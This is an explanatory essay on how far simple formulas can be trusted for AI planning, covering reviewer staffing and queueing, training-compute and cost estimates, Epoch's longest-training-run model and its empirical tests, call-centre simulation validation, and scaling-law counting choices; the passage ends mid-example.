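# How far simple formulas for AI compute and safety staffing can be trusted

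## What a closed-form estimate is and how it can leave something out

A closed-form estimate is a figure calculated directly from a fixed formula with a few inputs, without running a simulation. People who plan for AI rely heavily on such estimates to work out how much computing went into training a model, how many chips a service needs to answer its users, how much electricity data centres will draw, and how many people it takes to check AI systems' output. The arithmetic rarely goes beyond multiplication and division.

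*The Review Queue Collapse*, Nakrani's book chapter on human review of AI products, gives a typical staffing calculation. An AI system produces 12,000 outputs a day. A person takes 3 minutes on average to review one, and each reviewer has 5 hours a day for concentrated review.

$$\frac{12{,}000 \times 3 \text{ minutes}}{5 \times 60 \text{ minutes per reviewer}} = 120 \text{ reviewers}$$

The arithmetic is right, but whether 120 people could do the job depends on assumptions it leaves out. These are that nobody is ill or on leave, that each output needs only one review, and that reviewers are as quick and careful in the fifth hour as in the first. Reviews must also still take 3 minutes next year, when the system may be producing longer or stranger outputs, and the outputs must either arrive at an even pace or be able to wait until someone is free.

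Reviewers need spare capacity to keep pace with the work. Load is the work arriving per unit of time divided by the capacity to do it. Here, 36,000 minutes of work arrive each day and 120 reviewers supply 36,000 minutes, so the load is exactly 1. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI drafts, uses the standard result that waiting times grow without limit once load reaches 1. This happens because reviewers can't recover idle time from quiet hours, while surplus work from busy hours stays in the queue. The team therefore needs more than 120 reviewers, and the waiting-time formulas that call centres use can estimate how many more.

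### Terms for computing

Hardware estimates take the same form as the staffing sum but use their own units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes in one step. A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model.

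Hardware utilization is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a job achieves, and it is usually well under half. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training jobs on a collection of clusters at NVIDIA averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% considered healthy. Monitoring tools also show "GPU utilization", which is only the share of time the chip is running something and can be much higher. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured both while training models on six kinds of chip. When the chips processed one example at a time, they achieved around 1% of their peak FLOP/s, while "GPU utilization" was 40–55% on the NVIDIA chips and 100% on an AMD one.

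Load and hardware utilization are easy to confuse, partly because writers on queues often call load "utilization" too. Suppose a cluster achieves 20% of its peak FLOP/s, and users' requests take up 95% of that. Its hardware utilization is 0.20 and its load is 0.95. The cluster is nearly full despite its low hardware utilization, and it has little room for more requests until engineers make it run more efficiently.

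In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI calculate the cost of training a model from its training compute. They divide the compute by the chip's peak FLOP/s, the hardware utilization and 3,600 seconds per hour to get chip-hours, then multiply by the price of a chip-hour. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu assume utilization is mostly between 15% and 35% and the price is mostly between $1.50 and $3. Across those ranges, the cost of the same run varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

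### Five kinds of omission

Uncertain inputs are at least visible in the formula. An omission is harder to spot, and it comes in five kinds.

- A missing term. The cost formula prices one training run, but Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.
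- A changing quantity treated as constant. If the work of review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys only 2.6 years, as Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates.
- An average used in place of a spread. In 1997 officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned for a river crest of 49 feet, the single figure in the forecast; the water rose above 50 and breached the dikes, in the account that Savage (2002), in *The Flaw of Averages*, gives.
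- Dependence treated as independence. Waymo's driverless cars only occasionally ask a human to confirm what to do at a dark traffic light, but when a power cut darkened lights across San Francisco in December 2025 the requests came in what Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) calls a "concentrated spike", and a backlog formed.
- Feedback from the result to the inputs. A provider that is short of capacity moves users to a faster, weaker model, and the users who get bad answers ask again, which adds to the load (Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, works this case out).

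The least intuitive of these problems is that using an average rate in a formula can give the wrong average time. If a reviewer clears 10 items an hour on half of all days and 2 an hour on the other half, the average rate is 6, so a batch of 60 items should take 10 hours. But the batch takes 6 hours at the fast pace and 30 at the slow pace, an average of 18.

This happens because the formula divides by the uncertain rate. Time is 60 divided by the rate, so a fall in the rate adds far more hours than an equal rise saves. When a formula only multiplies by the uncertain quantity, using the average gives the right total. For example, 12,000 reviews that average 3 minutes take 36,000 minutes, however much their lengths vary. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare also explains that calculating from averages gives the right answer only when the relation is linear.

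Even the 18-hour figure assumes that a batch begun at the slow pace continues at that pace to the end. If the pace instead changes at random with each five-hour working day, fast days make up for slow ones and the expected time drops to about 11 hours. How wrong the average is therefore depends on both how much the pace varies and how long the slow spells last.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the quantities are related. Suppose half of days are quiet, with 8,000 outputs, and half are busy, with 16,000. Suppose also that the material is harder on busy days, so a review takes 4 minutes instead of 2. The daily averages are still 12,000 outputs and 3 minutes per review, which multiply to 36,000 minutes of work. But the actual average is 40,000 minutes, which requires 133 reviewers, and a busy day requires 213.

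### Which omissions matter

Every formula leaves out nearly everything, so a list of omissions is not by itself an objection. An omission matters when the missing factor is a decisive variable, meaning that including it would change the decision the estimate is used to make, not just slightly change the estimate.

Sanabria's example shows how to look for one. A provider can answer a query with a strong model that occupies a slot on the hardware for 100 milliseconds, or with a weak one that needs 60. Counted per query, the weak model frees 40% of the capacity. Now let the weak model fail 60% of the time, and let 80% of the disappointed users try again. Then 48% of answers lead to another request, which can fail in its turn, and the average number of attempts per task is

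$$1 + 0.48 + 0.48^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.48} \approx 1.92$$

At 60 milliseconds each, that comes to 115 milliseconds. The switch that was supposed to relieve the system takes up 15% more of it.

The break-even point is a q of 40%, where q is the share of answers that come back, because 60 divided by (1 − q) then equals 100. Below that, a planner can ignore retries and still choose correctly. Retries change the decision about capacity but not the one about electricity, because the weak model draws half the power. It still saves 42% of the energy per task with all retries included, and would save some until the share reached about 70%. Sanabria chose these numbers for illustration, but a planner can test any formula the same way, by solving for the value at which the decision flips and then asking whether the true value could plausibly lie on the other side.

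The same test applies to the review estimates. Nakrani's chapter opens with a support team of five whose AI system produced 18,400 drafts in four days. A clear-cut draft took 2 minutes to review, an ambiguous one took 6, and one that required reading the customer's history took 15. Even if every draft had been clear-cut, review would have taken more than 600 hours, and five people could supply only about 100, so the load was above 6. A one-line calculation before launch would have shown that the plan could not work, and accounting for spread or rework would not have changed that result.

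The situation is different for a company that has 12,000 outputs to review each day and can afford 130 reviewers. Its average review time of 3 minutes might come from 84% of cases taking 2 minutes, 12% taking 6 and 4% taking 15. If the share of the hardest cases rises from 4% to 8% and the share of the easiest falls to 80%, the average rises to 3.52 minutes and the company needs 141 reviewers. The share of hard cases can therefore determine whether the company can afford enough reviewers, but the calculation that gave 120 leaves it out.

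### The case for simple formulas

The record of forecasting gives reason to hesitate before replacing a simple formula with a more detailed model. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, the complex methods had 27% more error on average. Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand and explain it, however many variables it has. They argue that this makes mistakes and important omissions easier to detect, and that forecasters can use complicated methods to produce whatever result supports a client's plans. That kind of bias is harder to hide in a formula with three inputs.

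That verdict is now out of date in one respect. *The Complexity Router* (2026) describes a long-running series of forecasting competitions in which hybrids of statistics and machine learning began to beat purely statistical methods in the fourth round. Machine learning did better still in the fifth, on retail sales, where enough data existed. That condition is important because someone planning review staff for a product that did not exist last year has nothing like the years of daily sales data a retailer can learn from.

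Adding detail to a model can make its estimates more uncertain when there are no observations to check it against beyond those used to build it. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied such models in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*. In a model of radioactive waste leaking from a repository, the number of inputs that materially affected the result rose from one to six as modellers added the surrounding buffer, the rock and the living environment, and the uncertainty grew at every step. Puy and colleagues also note that a small share of a model's inputs usually accounts for most of the effect. A short formula may therefore work well if it contains the right inputs.

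This proviso is important because a narrow range may only mean that the modeller left out some of the uncertainty. Puy and colleagues give an example from irrigation. About 50 equations exist for the rate at which a reference crop loses water, and two of the most common can differ by a factor of two or more. An irrigation estimate that uses only one equation looks much more certain than one that allows for the choice, but the extra certainty is unjustified.

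Simple formulas can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips whose reported hardware utilization was 54%, among the best in the fleet, while counters on the chips measured 26%. The software's formula for counting FLOP did not account for one component of a newer model design. Checking the formula was easy once someone had a second measurement, but until then the job looked like a success.

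Some omissions can be fixed with a small change to the formula. *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Passenger Assistance Demand for Rail Station Workforce Planning* (2026) keeps a one-line capacity formula but applies it to the busiest hours instead of the average ones, and reduces each worker's assumed capacity by a safety margin. A 20% margin would raise the estimate from 120 reviewers to 150.

### What a simulation adds

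A discrete-event simulation is a program that models individual arrivals, waits and completions. For the review team, it would release outputs in bursts, draw a review time for each, send some back as rework and record every wait. It could then show the length of the queue at four in the afternoon, or the P99 wait, which 99% of cases stay below.

Anyone running the simulation in *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (2026), a study of how to staff a service when demand is uncertain, must supply arrival times, service times and the time each customer will wait before giving up. The simulation also needs a rule for customers who are being served when a shift ends and fewer staff remain. The paper's rule is that their service later resumes where it stopped. Few earlier studies mention this problem, but a reviewer who had to restart a long file would make the queue longer.

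Simulations can also repeat the mistakes of formulas, and they run without an error message when they do. In a Monte Carlo simulation, Denain and Wu ran their cost formula 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run they drew one utilization and one price and applied them to all the models, reasoning that both depend largely on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low values would have cancelled out, making the total look more certain than it was.

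A formula and a simulation can be used together. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates the work of teams that combine developers with AI agents, but first screens the teams with a formula. The formula subtracts the hours that developers lose to communicating with one another from their total hours, and rules out any team with a negative result. Even for teams that pass, monitoring the agents can take more hours than the developers have early in the simulation, while documentation is thin.

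## How a formula is tested, with the longest training run as the example

Checking a formula's algebra, calibrating it and validating it are different steps that are easily confused. Checking the algebra shows only that the answer follows from the assumptions. Calibration means choosing inputs so that the formula matches known data. A planner who times last month's reviews and finds that they average 3 minutes has calibrated the staffing formula from the previous section, but has not tested it. A planner who is free to adjust the inputs can make almost any formula fit last month's data. Validation means checking the output against data not used to build or calibrate the formula, such as next month's backlog.

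*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) separates conceptual validity, which concerns a model's assumptions, from operational validity, which concerns the accuracy of its output. A model can have either kind of validity without the other.

People also check formulas by comparing them with simulations. Sargent counts comparison with another model as a test when that model is itself valid, but a simulation that shares the formula's assumptions gives no independent reason to think it is valid. For example, the company that had 12,000 outputs a day could afford 130 reviewers. A simulation that draws review times averaging 3 minutes will confirm that the team keeps up, at a load of 0.92. But if the share of the hardest cases has since doubled, the real load is 1.08, and running the simulation for longer would not reveal this.

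Researchers who reconstruct images from indirect measurements call this mistake an "inverse crime". Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defines it as using the same theory, or nearly the same, both to produce artificial test data and to interpret them. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging the inside of an object with electric currents, describes a researcher who simulates measurements with the model that the reconstruction method already contains, adds no noise, and is pleased to get the original image back. The remedy is to generate the test data with an independent model. Testing a method on data from its own model still has some use, because a method that fails this test must contain a mistake.

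### The longest training run

How long should a developer spend training a large model? A longer run gets more work out of the same chips, but a developer who waits can buy better ones. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula at Epoch AI. Their developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a fixed deadline T. If the run starts at time S, each dollar buys chips with a speed of H₀e^(gS), where g is the yearly growth rate of computing speed per dollar. By the deadline, each dollar has produced this much computing:

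$$F(S) = (T - S)\,H_0 e^{gS}$$

Waiting shrinks the first factor and raises the second. To find the best balance, differentiate with respect to S:

$$\frac{dF}{dS} = H_0 e^{gS}\,\big[g(T - S) - 1\big]$$

This is zero when T − S = 1/g. The best length therefore depends only on how fast chips improve, not on the deadline or the chips' starting quality. Epoch had estimated that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.281 and the best length about 42.6 months.

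Suppose the deadline is six years away. A developer who starts now gets six years of training on today's chips. One who waits 2.44 years has 3.56 years left on chips that are twice as good, which is worth 7.1 years on today's. One who waits five years has one year left on chips about four times as good, which is worth 4.1 years on today's.

While chips improve during the wait, budgets also grow, and so does algorithmic efficiency, because better methods need less compute for the same result. Budget growth and algorithmic progress each multiply the value of waiting by another exponential, so the growth rates add up and the best run gets shorter.

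| What improves during the wait | Growth rate per year, 2022 inputs | Limit, 2022 inputs | Limit in the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 42.6 months | 42.6 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 14.6 months | 9.96 months |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.12 months | 9.12 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months | 5.4 months |

The last column comes from an outside test, described below, that used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. The limits in that column imply that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every nine months. The 2022 figure was 15 months, which Sevilla and colleagues took from computer vision research and called their biggest uncertainty.

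All of these limits assume that the developer buys every chip at the start. If the developer can add chips during the run as money comes in, a growing budget alone is no reason to wait, and the limit for chips and budgets rises from 9.12 months back to 42.6. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, because the training method may be more or less fixed once the run starts. A growing budget then adds to the case for waiting, because more of the computing happens late in the run and a later start loses less of it. Epoch added the calculation for this case in May 2026 and got 10.2 months. Renting changes the answer more. A developer who can rent any number of chips does best to wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on many of them, so Sevilla and colleagues do not expect the formula to apply when the run needs only a small share of the chips available to rent.

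### Checking the algebra

One way to check a derivation is to reach the same result by another route. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues had done this in 1999, half in jest, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They fixed the amount of work instead of the deadline and asked when a scientist should buy a computer to finish soonest. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, waiting gets the work done sooner only if the calculation would take more than 26 months on today's machines, which is again 1/g. For a job of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than by starting at once.

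The 2022 derivation was correct, but one of its inputs was wrong. An older copy of *The longest training run* gives the growth of budgets as 1.03 a year in one calculation and 3.84 in a later one. The second figure produced a strictest limit of 2.5 months instead of 6.5. Epoch corrected it in June 2023 after Nick Gabrieli noticed the error, although the summary at the top of the article still gives "less than 3 months" for developers who can't upgrade their chips. GPT-4 took 95 days to train, so anyone who had tested the 2.5-month limit against data would have rejected it, and might have blamed the theory rather than the wrong input.

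A more detailed model can also test a formula's simplifications. The derivation assumes that chips improve smoothly, but they improve with each new release. Sevilla and colleagues expected this difference to change the best run length by a few months at most, but in the basic version of the formula it can change the length by about a year. If new chips arrive every two years and each generation is 1.75 times as good per dollar, the best run starts on a release date and lasts from 32 to 56 months, depending on where the deadline falls. Nobody plans runs that long, so the correction changes no decision. Only evidence about developers can show whether they work to deadlines at all.

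### The 2023 test

In 2023 a student mentored by Epoch's researchers compared the model with past training runs. The combined dataset had 746 runs, but only 95 were usable, mostly because the other runs' lengths weren't recorded. The longest usable run took 4,320 hours, or about six months, which exceeded the strictest limit of 5.4 months but none of the others.

The failure is not clear-cut, because it depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress and on what counts as the length of a run. The run's length and its year, 2019, match OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI trained it for 180 days, but restarts and reversions to earlier versions spread that training over ten months. Epoch AI's current list of run lengths gives 296 days. The model's deadline is a calendar date, which favours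 the longer figure, and 296 days would break the 9.12-month limit too. But 180 days would have passed even under Epoch's own strictest limit of 6.5 months.

Slightly exceeding the limit also worsens the result very little. A run of x times the best length achieves x·e^(1−x) of the best possible result, and this curve is flat near its top. Training for six months instead of 5.4 loses about half a percent. A run of twice the best length loses only 26%, and one of half the best length loses 18%. A developer with another reason to train for longer or shorter could easily accept such losses.

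The limits that held were not tested hard either. No run in the data came close to 42.6 months, so a limit twice as long would have held too. The longest run might also be among the 651 left out of the data.

The student therefore looked at whether developers behaved as the model describes. If they timed their runs to get the most from improving hardware, they should have used recent chips. Their chips were on average 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed each dollar bought. Longer runs should also have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, because their developers had started earlier. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had four data points. Restricting the sample to runs of more than 100 hours, or to those above 10²⁰ FLOP, made no difference.

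The student also asked developers. Many did not reply, but people around EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that hardware and software progress were too unpredictable for anyone to plan around in this way. The student thought there was a more than 95% chance that the model misdescribes past decisions, but still found the limits it gives plausible. In Sargent's terms, the evidence against the model's conceptual validity was much stronger than the evidence against its output.

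Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that developers need not calculate the best length, because at any time, whichever lab has the most compute-intensive model will have happened to train for about the right time. If so, the largest models should have trained for close to the optimal time. But GPT-4 trained for 95 days, Gemini 1.0 Ultra for 100 and Llama 3.1-405B for 89. Competition has not pushed the leading labs to the formula's optimum, and they seem to have stopped early for some other reason.

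In a later reply to the test, Epoch explained that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Epoch still defended a limit of about a year, at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. The two positions are compatible because pressure to release early makes runs shorter than the formula suggests. An upper limit can therefore hold even though the reasoning behind it doesn't describe what developers do.

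### Run lengths in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Epoch AI updated the version of the model that includes progress in chips and algorithms. With algorithmic efficiency tripling and chips improving by a factor of 1.35 each year, the limit on a training run is 12/(ln 3 + ln 1.35), or 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training times of 38 leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027.

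Chips have since improved faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. At that rate, the basic limit falls from 42.6 months to about 30, but the 8.6-month limit falls only to 8.0, because algorithms account for most of the growth in that version.

The choice of limit matters more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum, which moves the date when runs stop getting longer by two years, to about 2029. That is a large difference for a forecast of training compute. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, so once runs stop lengthening, growth would fall from 4.8 times a year to 3.2 times unless developers added chips faster.

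The same figures show that the versions of the formula that include budgets are circular. They use the growth of training compute to measure growing budgets and better chips, but part of that growth came from longer runs, and the formula is supposed to determine run length. Sevilla and colleagues judged the effect to be small in 2022, but it isn't small on the later figures. Entering the full growth factor of 4.8 gives a limit of 7.7 months, while entering 3.2, the factor with run length held constant, gives 10.3 months.

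There are few recent observations to test this against. Epoch AI's list contains no run published after July 2025. Its 2025 entries include Grok 3, the largest model on the list by training compute, which trained for 90 days, and the much smaller EXAONE 4.0, which trained for 133 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 and took slightly less time, so the trend towards longer runs does not appear among the very largest models on the list.

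For 2026, one small training run is well documented. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, followed by 7 days of mid-training. The developers used A100 chips, a 2020 design, so some developers still train on old hardware. Outsiders can only guess how long the leading labs' runs last. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blog post that estimates training dates by quizzing models about daily news, describes pre-training at these labs as taking several months and suggests that Anthropic built several releases on a single run. If labs reuse one base model, the time between releases is a poor guide to the length of a run.

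The formula also leaves out safety pauses, which can affect timing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safety precautions, and that its largest planned run was on hold. If a run pauses halfway, it is unclear which days to count, as with OpenAI Five.

No leading language model on record since 2020 was trained for longer than the 8.6-month limit, and none was trained for long enough to test the limit well. This evidence is good enough for a forecaster who needs to rule out three-year runs, but it is little help to a regulator who plans periodic visits to data centres, because inspectors might miss short runs.

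### Testing a simulation against a call centre

Simulations need validation as much as formulas do, but are harder to test. A simulation gives the average result of many simulated days, and each real day happens only once, so even a perfect simulation's average would differ from the actual result on most days by chance.

Koole, Li and Ding (2024), in *Call center data analysis and model validation*, worked out how to allow for this. They used 2014 records from a Rotterdam call centre, covering more than 1.5 million calls and 312 agents. Unusually, the records also showed what agents did between calls, including their breaks. For each of 237 days, they ran a simulation 1,000 times and compared the results with the actual service level, the share of callers answered within 60 seconds.

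Koole and colleagues split the gap between simulation and reality into three parts: model error, which comes from wrong assumptions, random noise, which is chance variation on the day, and forecast error. Forecasts of call numbers are often bad, so forecast error would have been much larger than the other two. They avoided most of it by giving the simulation the actual number of calls in each half-hour, and they call what is left the "cheating factor". No planner knows the actual numbers in advance, and those numbers are partly luck, since a half-hour with 50 calls may have been one in which 45 were likely.

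To measure noise and cheating together, they deliberately committed an inverse crime. They treated one simulated day as reality, redrew the number of calls at random, and used the same simulation to predict that day. This removes model error, so any remaining gap must come from noise and cheating. The gap averaged 3 percentage points of service level, and even a perfect model would not beat that.

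They worked through the subtraction for a version with the standard textbook assumptions. Its predictions were too high by 3.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The gap from noise and cheating had an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 3.7. Averages subtract directly, which leaves a bias of 3.5 points. Standard deviations of independent errors subtract as squares:

$$\sqrt{5^2 - 3.7^2} \approx 3.4$$

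They estimated from these two numbers, assuming a normal distribution, that the model's average error was 4.0 points, ignoring direction, compared with an uncorrected gap of 4.5. Because the correction was small, they reported uncorrected gaps for all nine versions of the simulation.

| Version of the simulation | Average gap in service level (points) | Average gap in waiting time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
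| Actual arrival times and the day's own handling times | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Random arrivals at the actual rate | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| As above, with exponential handling times | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Handling times estimated from each agent's record | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| No time for finishing up after a call | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Exponential handling times and patience | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| Exponential patience | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| One set of handling times for the whole year | 5.7 | 12.5 |
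| No breaks | 8.5 | 17.3 |

Patience here is how long a caller will wait before hanging up. How unrealistic an assumption looked was a poor guide to how much error it caused. The Erlang C formula, the standard one for queues with several servers, assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, which is mathematically convenient. That distribution fits the real handling times badly, but using it did no harm as long as the daily average was right. Leaving out breaks, which took up only 6.7% of agents' time, nearly tripled the error. Leaving out the time agents spent finishing up after a call, about 3 seconds on average, raised the error from 3.0 points to 4.2.

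The version with exponential handling times scored slightly better than the more realistic one because two errors partly offset each other. All nine versions were too optimistic. The real service level beat the median prediction on only 13% to 35% of days, compared with the half expected from an unbiased simulation. Exponential handling times vary more than real ones, which makes simulated queues longer and offsets part of the optimism. A planner who kept that version because it scored best would be relying on those errors to keep cancelling out.

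A planner also couldn't expect a gap as small as 3 points in practice, because the best versions used each day's actual calls, staffing and average handling time, which are known only afterwards. The version that estimated handling times from each agent's record is closer to what a planner could do, but Koole and colleagues fitted those estimates to the same year of data they tested them on. Its gap of 4.1 points is therefore partly a result of calibration, and a stricter test would use calls from 2015.

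## Estimating how much compute a model was trained with

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their largest models, so most available figures are estimates by outsiders, who use two formulas. One counts the arithmetic that a model's design requires, and the other counts the arithmetic that its chips could have done in the time they ran.

### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a grid of parameters. Each layer computes y = Wx, where x is the input list, W is the grid and y is the output list. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. This computation is called the forward pass, and it produces a prediction of the next token.

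In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the guess. Let g be the list of numbers describing how the error responds to each entry of y. The chips compute Wᵀg, which carries this information back to the previous layer, and gxᵀ, which shows how to adjust W. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP. The adjustment itself happens once for a whole batch of tokens and adds almost nothing per token. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

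$$C \approx (2 + 4)\,N D = 6ND$$

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers explain both formulas and give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A token counts towards D each time the model is trained on it. Another model in the guidelines was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is 10 trillion.

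6ND leaves out part of the cost of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. The comparisons take arithmetic but use no parameters, so N doesn't reflect them. The table of layer costs in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of models, makes it possible to work out how much is missing. Let L be the length of the text in tokens and w the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. In a standard design, the comparisons cost 4Lw FLOP per token in each layer. The layer's parameters number about 12w² and cost 24w², so the missing share is

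$$\frac{4Lw}{24w^2} = \frac{L}{6w}$$

For a width of 8,192, attention adds about 17% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 267% with texts of 131,072 tokens. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model isn't allowed to see, halves both figures. Developers usually keep texts short for most of pre-training, so the omission is normally small there, but it grows when a model trains on long chains of reasoning.

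The Commission's guidelines contain a mistake here. They offer 6ND for "large" models, defined as those with a number of parameters well above one twelfth of the context length. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with texts billions of tokens long. The halved formula, L/12w, shows that one twelfth of the context length should be compared with the model's width instead.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, an outsider who knows only the total and uses it as N will get an estimate eight times too high.

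Reinforcement learning causes an error in the other direction, making 6ND undercount compute. In this stage the model writes answers, software or another model scores them, and training favours the ones that scored well. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose the model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10. Per token of answer length, writing takes 200N FLOP and training takes 60N. Applying 6ND to the training tokens therefore counts only 60N of the 260N FLOP, or 23%. The formula also undercounts compute for synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written, if the developer discards most of it.

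### Counting chips and hours

The hardware formula starts from the machines:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{hardware utilization}$$

Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to complete pictures. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day or of one chip for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 0.3,

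$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 125 \times 10^{12} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

This figure includes attention and everything else the chips did, but OpenAI supplied only the chip type and the chip-days. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so Epoch also had to guess how many bits ImageGPT used for each number. It guessed 16 because a large company was training the model in 2020. The utilization is a guess too. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical of large runs, while Denain and Wu used mostly 15–35% in their cost estimates. Developers can also get utilization wrong if they rely on monitoring software, which reported about twice the real figure for the NVIDIA job. For these reasons, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

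If a chip fails and the run resumes from an earlier saved version of the model, the chips repeat the steps in between. The formula based on chip-hours counts these repeated steps, but the formula based on D usually doesn't. Neither formula includes abandoned runs or earlier experiments when it is applied only to the final run.

### Checking one formula against the other

When enough information is public to use both formulas, comparing their results can reveal a bad input. One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with about a billion parameters. The Commission multiplied 370,000 hours on H100 chips by an assumed 50% utilization and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For 6ND to give the same answer, the model would have to have been trained on 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the guidelines. Even 20% utilization would imply 44 trillion. The chip-hours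 may include other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one. This uncertainty doesn't change any decision, because the Commission used its examples only to justify a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and the other seven models are all near it.

Epoch's worked example shows why the check is useful. Epoch counts operations layer by layer for the original transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, and gets 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from one error in Epoch's count, which assumes that each attention unit takes 64 numbers per token as input, when it takes all 1,024. Correcting this raises the layer-by-layer count by 34%, to 9.3 × 10¹⁸.

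The mistake is easy to miss because Epoch's parameter count contains the same error but still comes to about the published 213 million. A second error cancels the first, because the count includes three separate vocabulary tables and the real model uses one shared table. Matching one known number was therefore weak evidence that the method was right, as it was for the call-centre simulation, where unrealistic handling times offset its optimism.

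### A counting choice that changed the answer

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following the 2020 rule would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, while one following the 2022 rule would train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text.

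DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6ND gives an estimate of 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Its successor, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute and did clearly better on most tests.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. The 2020 team had left out the vocabulary table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers. The omission mattered because the team had fitted its rule to many small models, and the table makes up most of a very small model but very little of a large one.

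An invented example shows how this distorts the exponent. Suppose the 2022 rule is correct and a developer goes from a model of 10 million parameters to one of 100 million, with ten times as much text. Compute rises by a factor of 100, and the exponent is 0.5. Now suppose the table accounts for 9 million parameters of the small model and 36 million of the large one. Without it, the models have 1 million and 64 million parameters. Size appears to grow by a factor of 64 and compute by 640, so the exponent becomes

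$$\frac{\ln 64}{\ln 640} \approx 0.64$$

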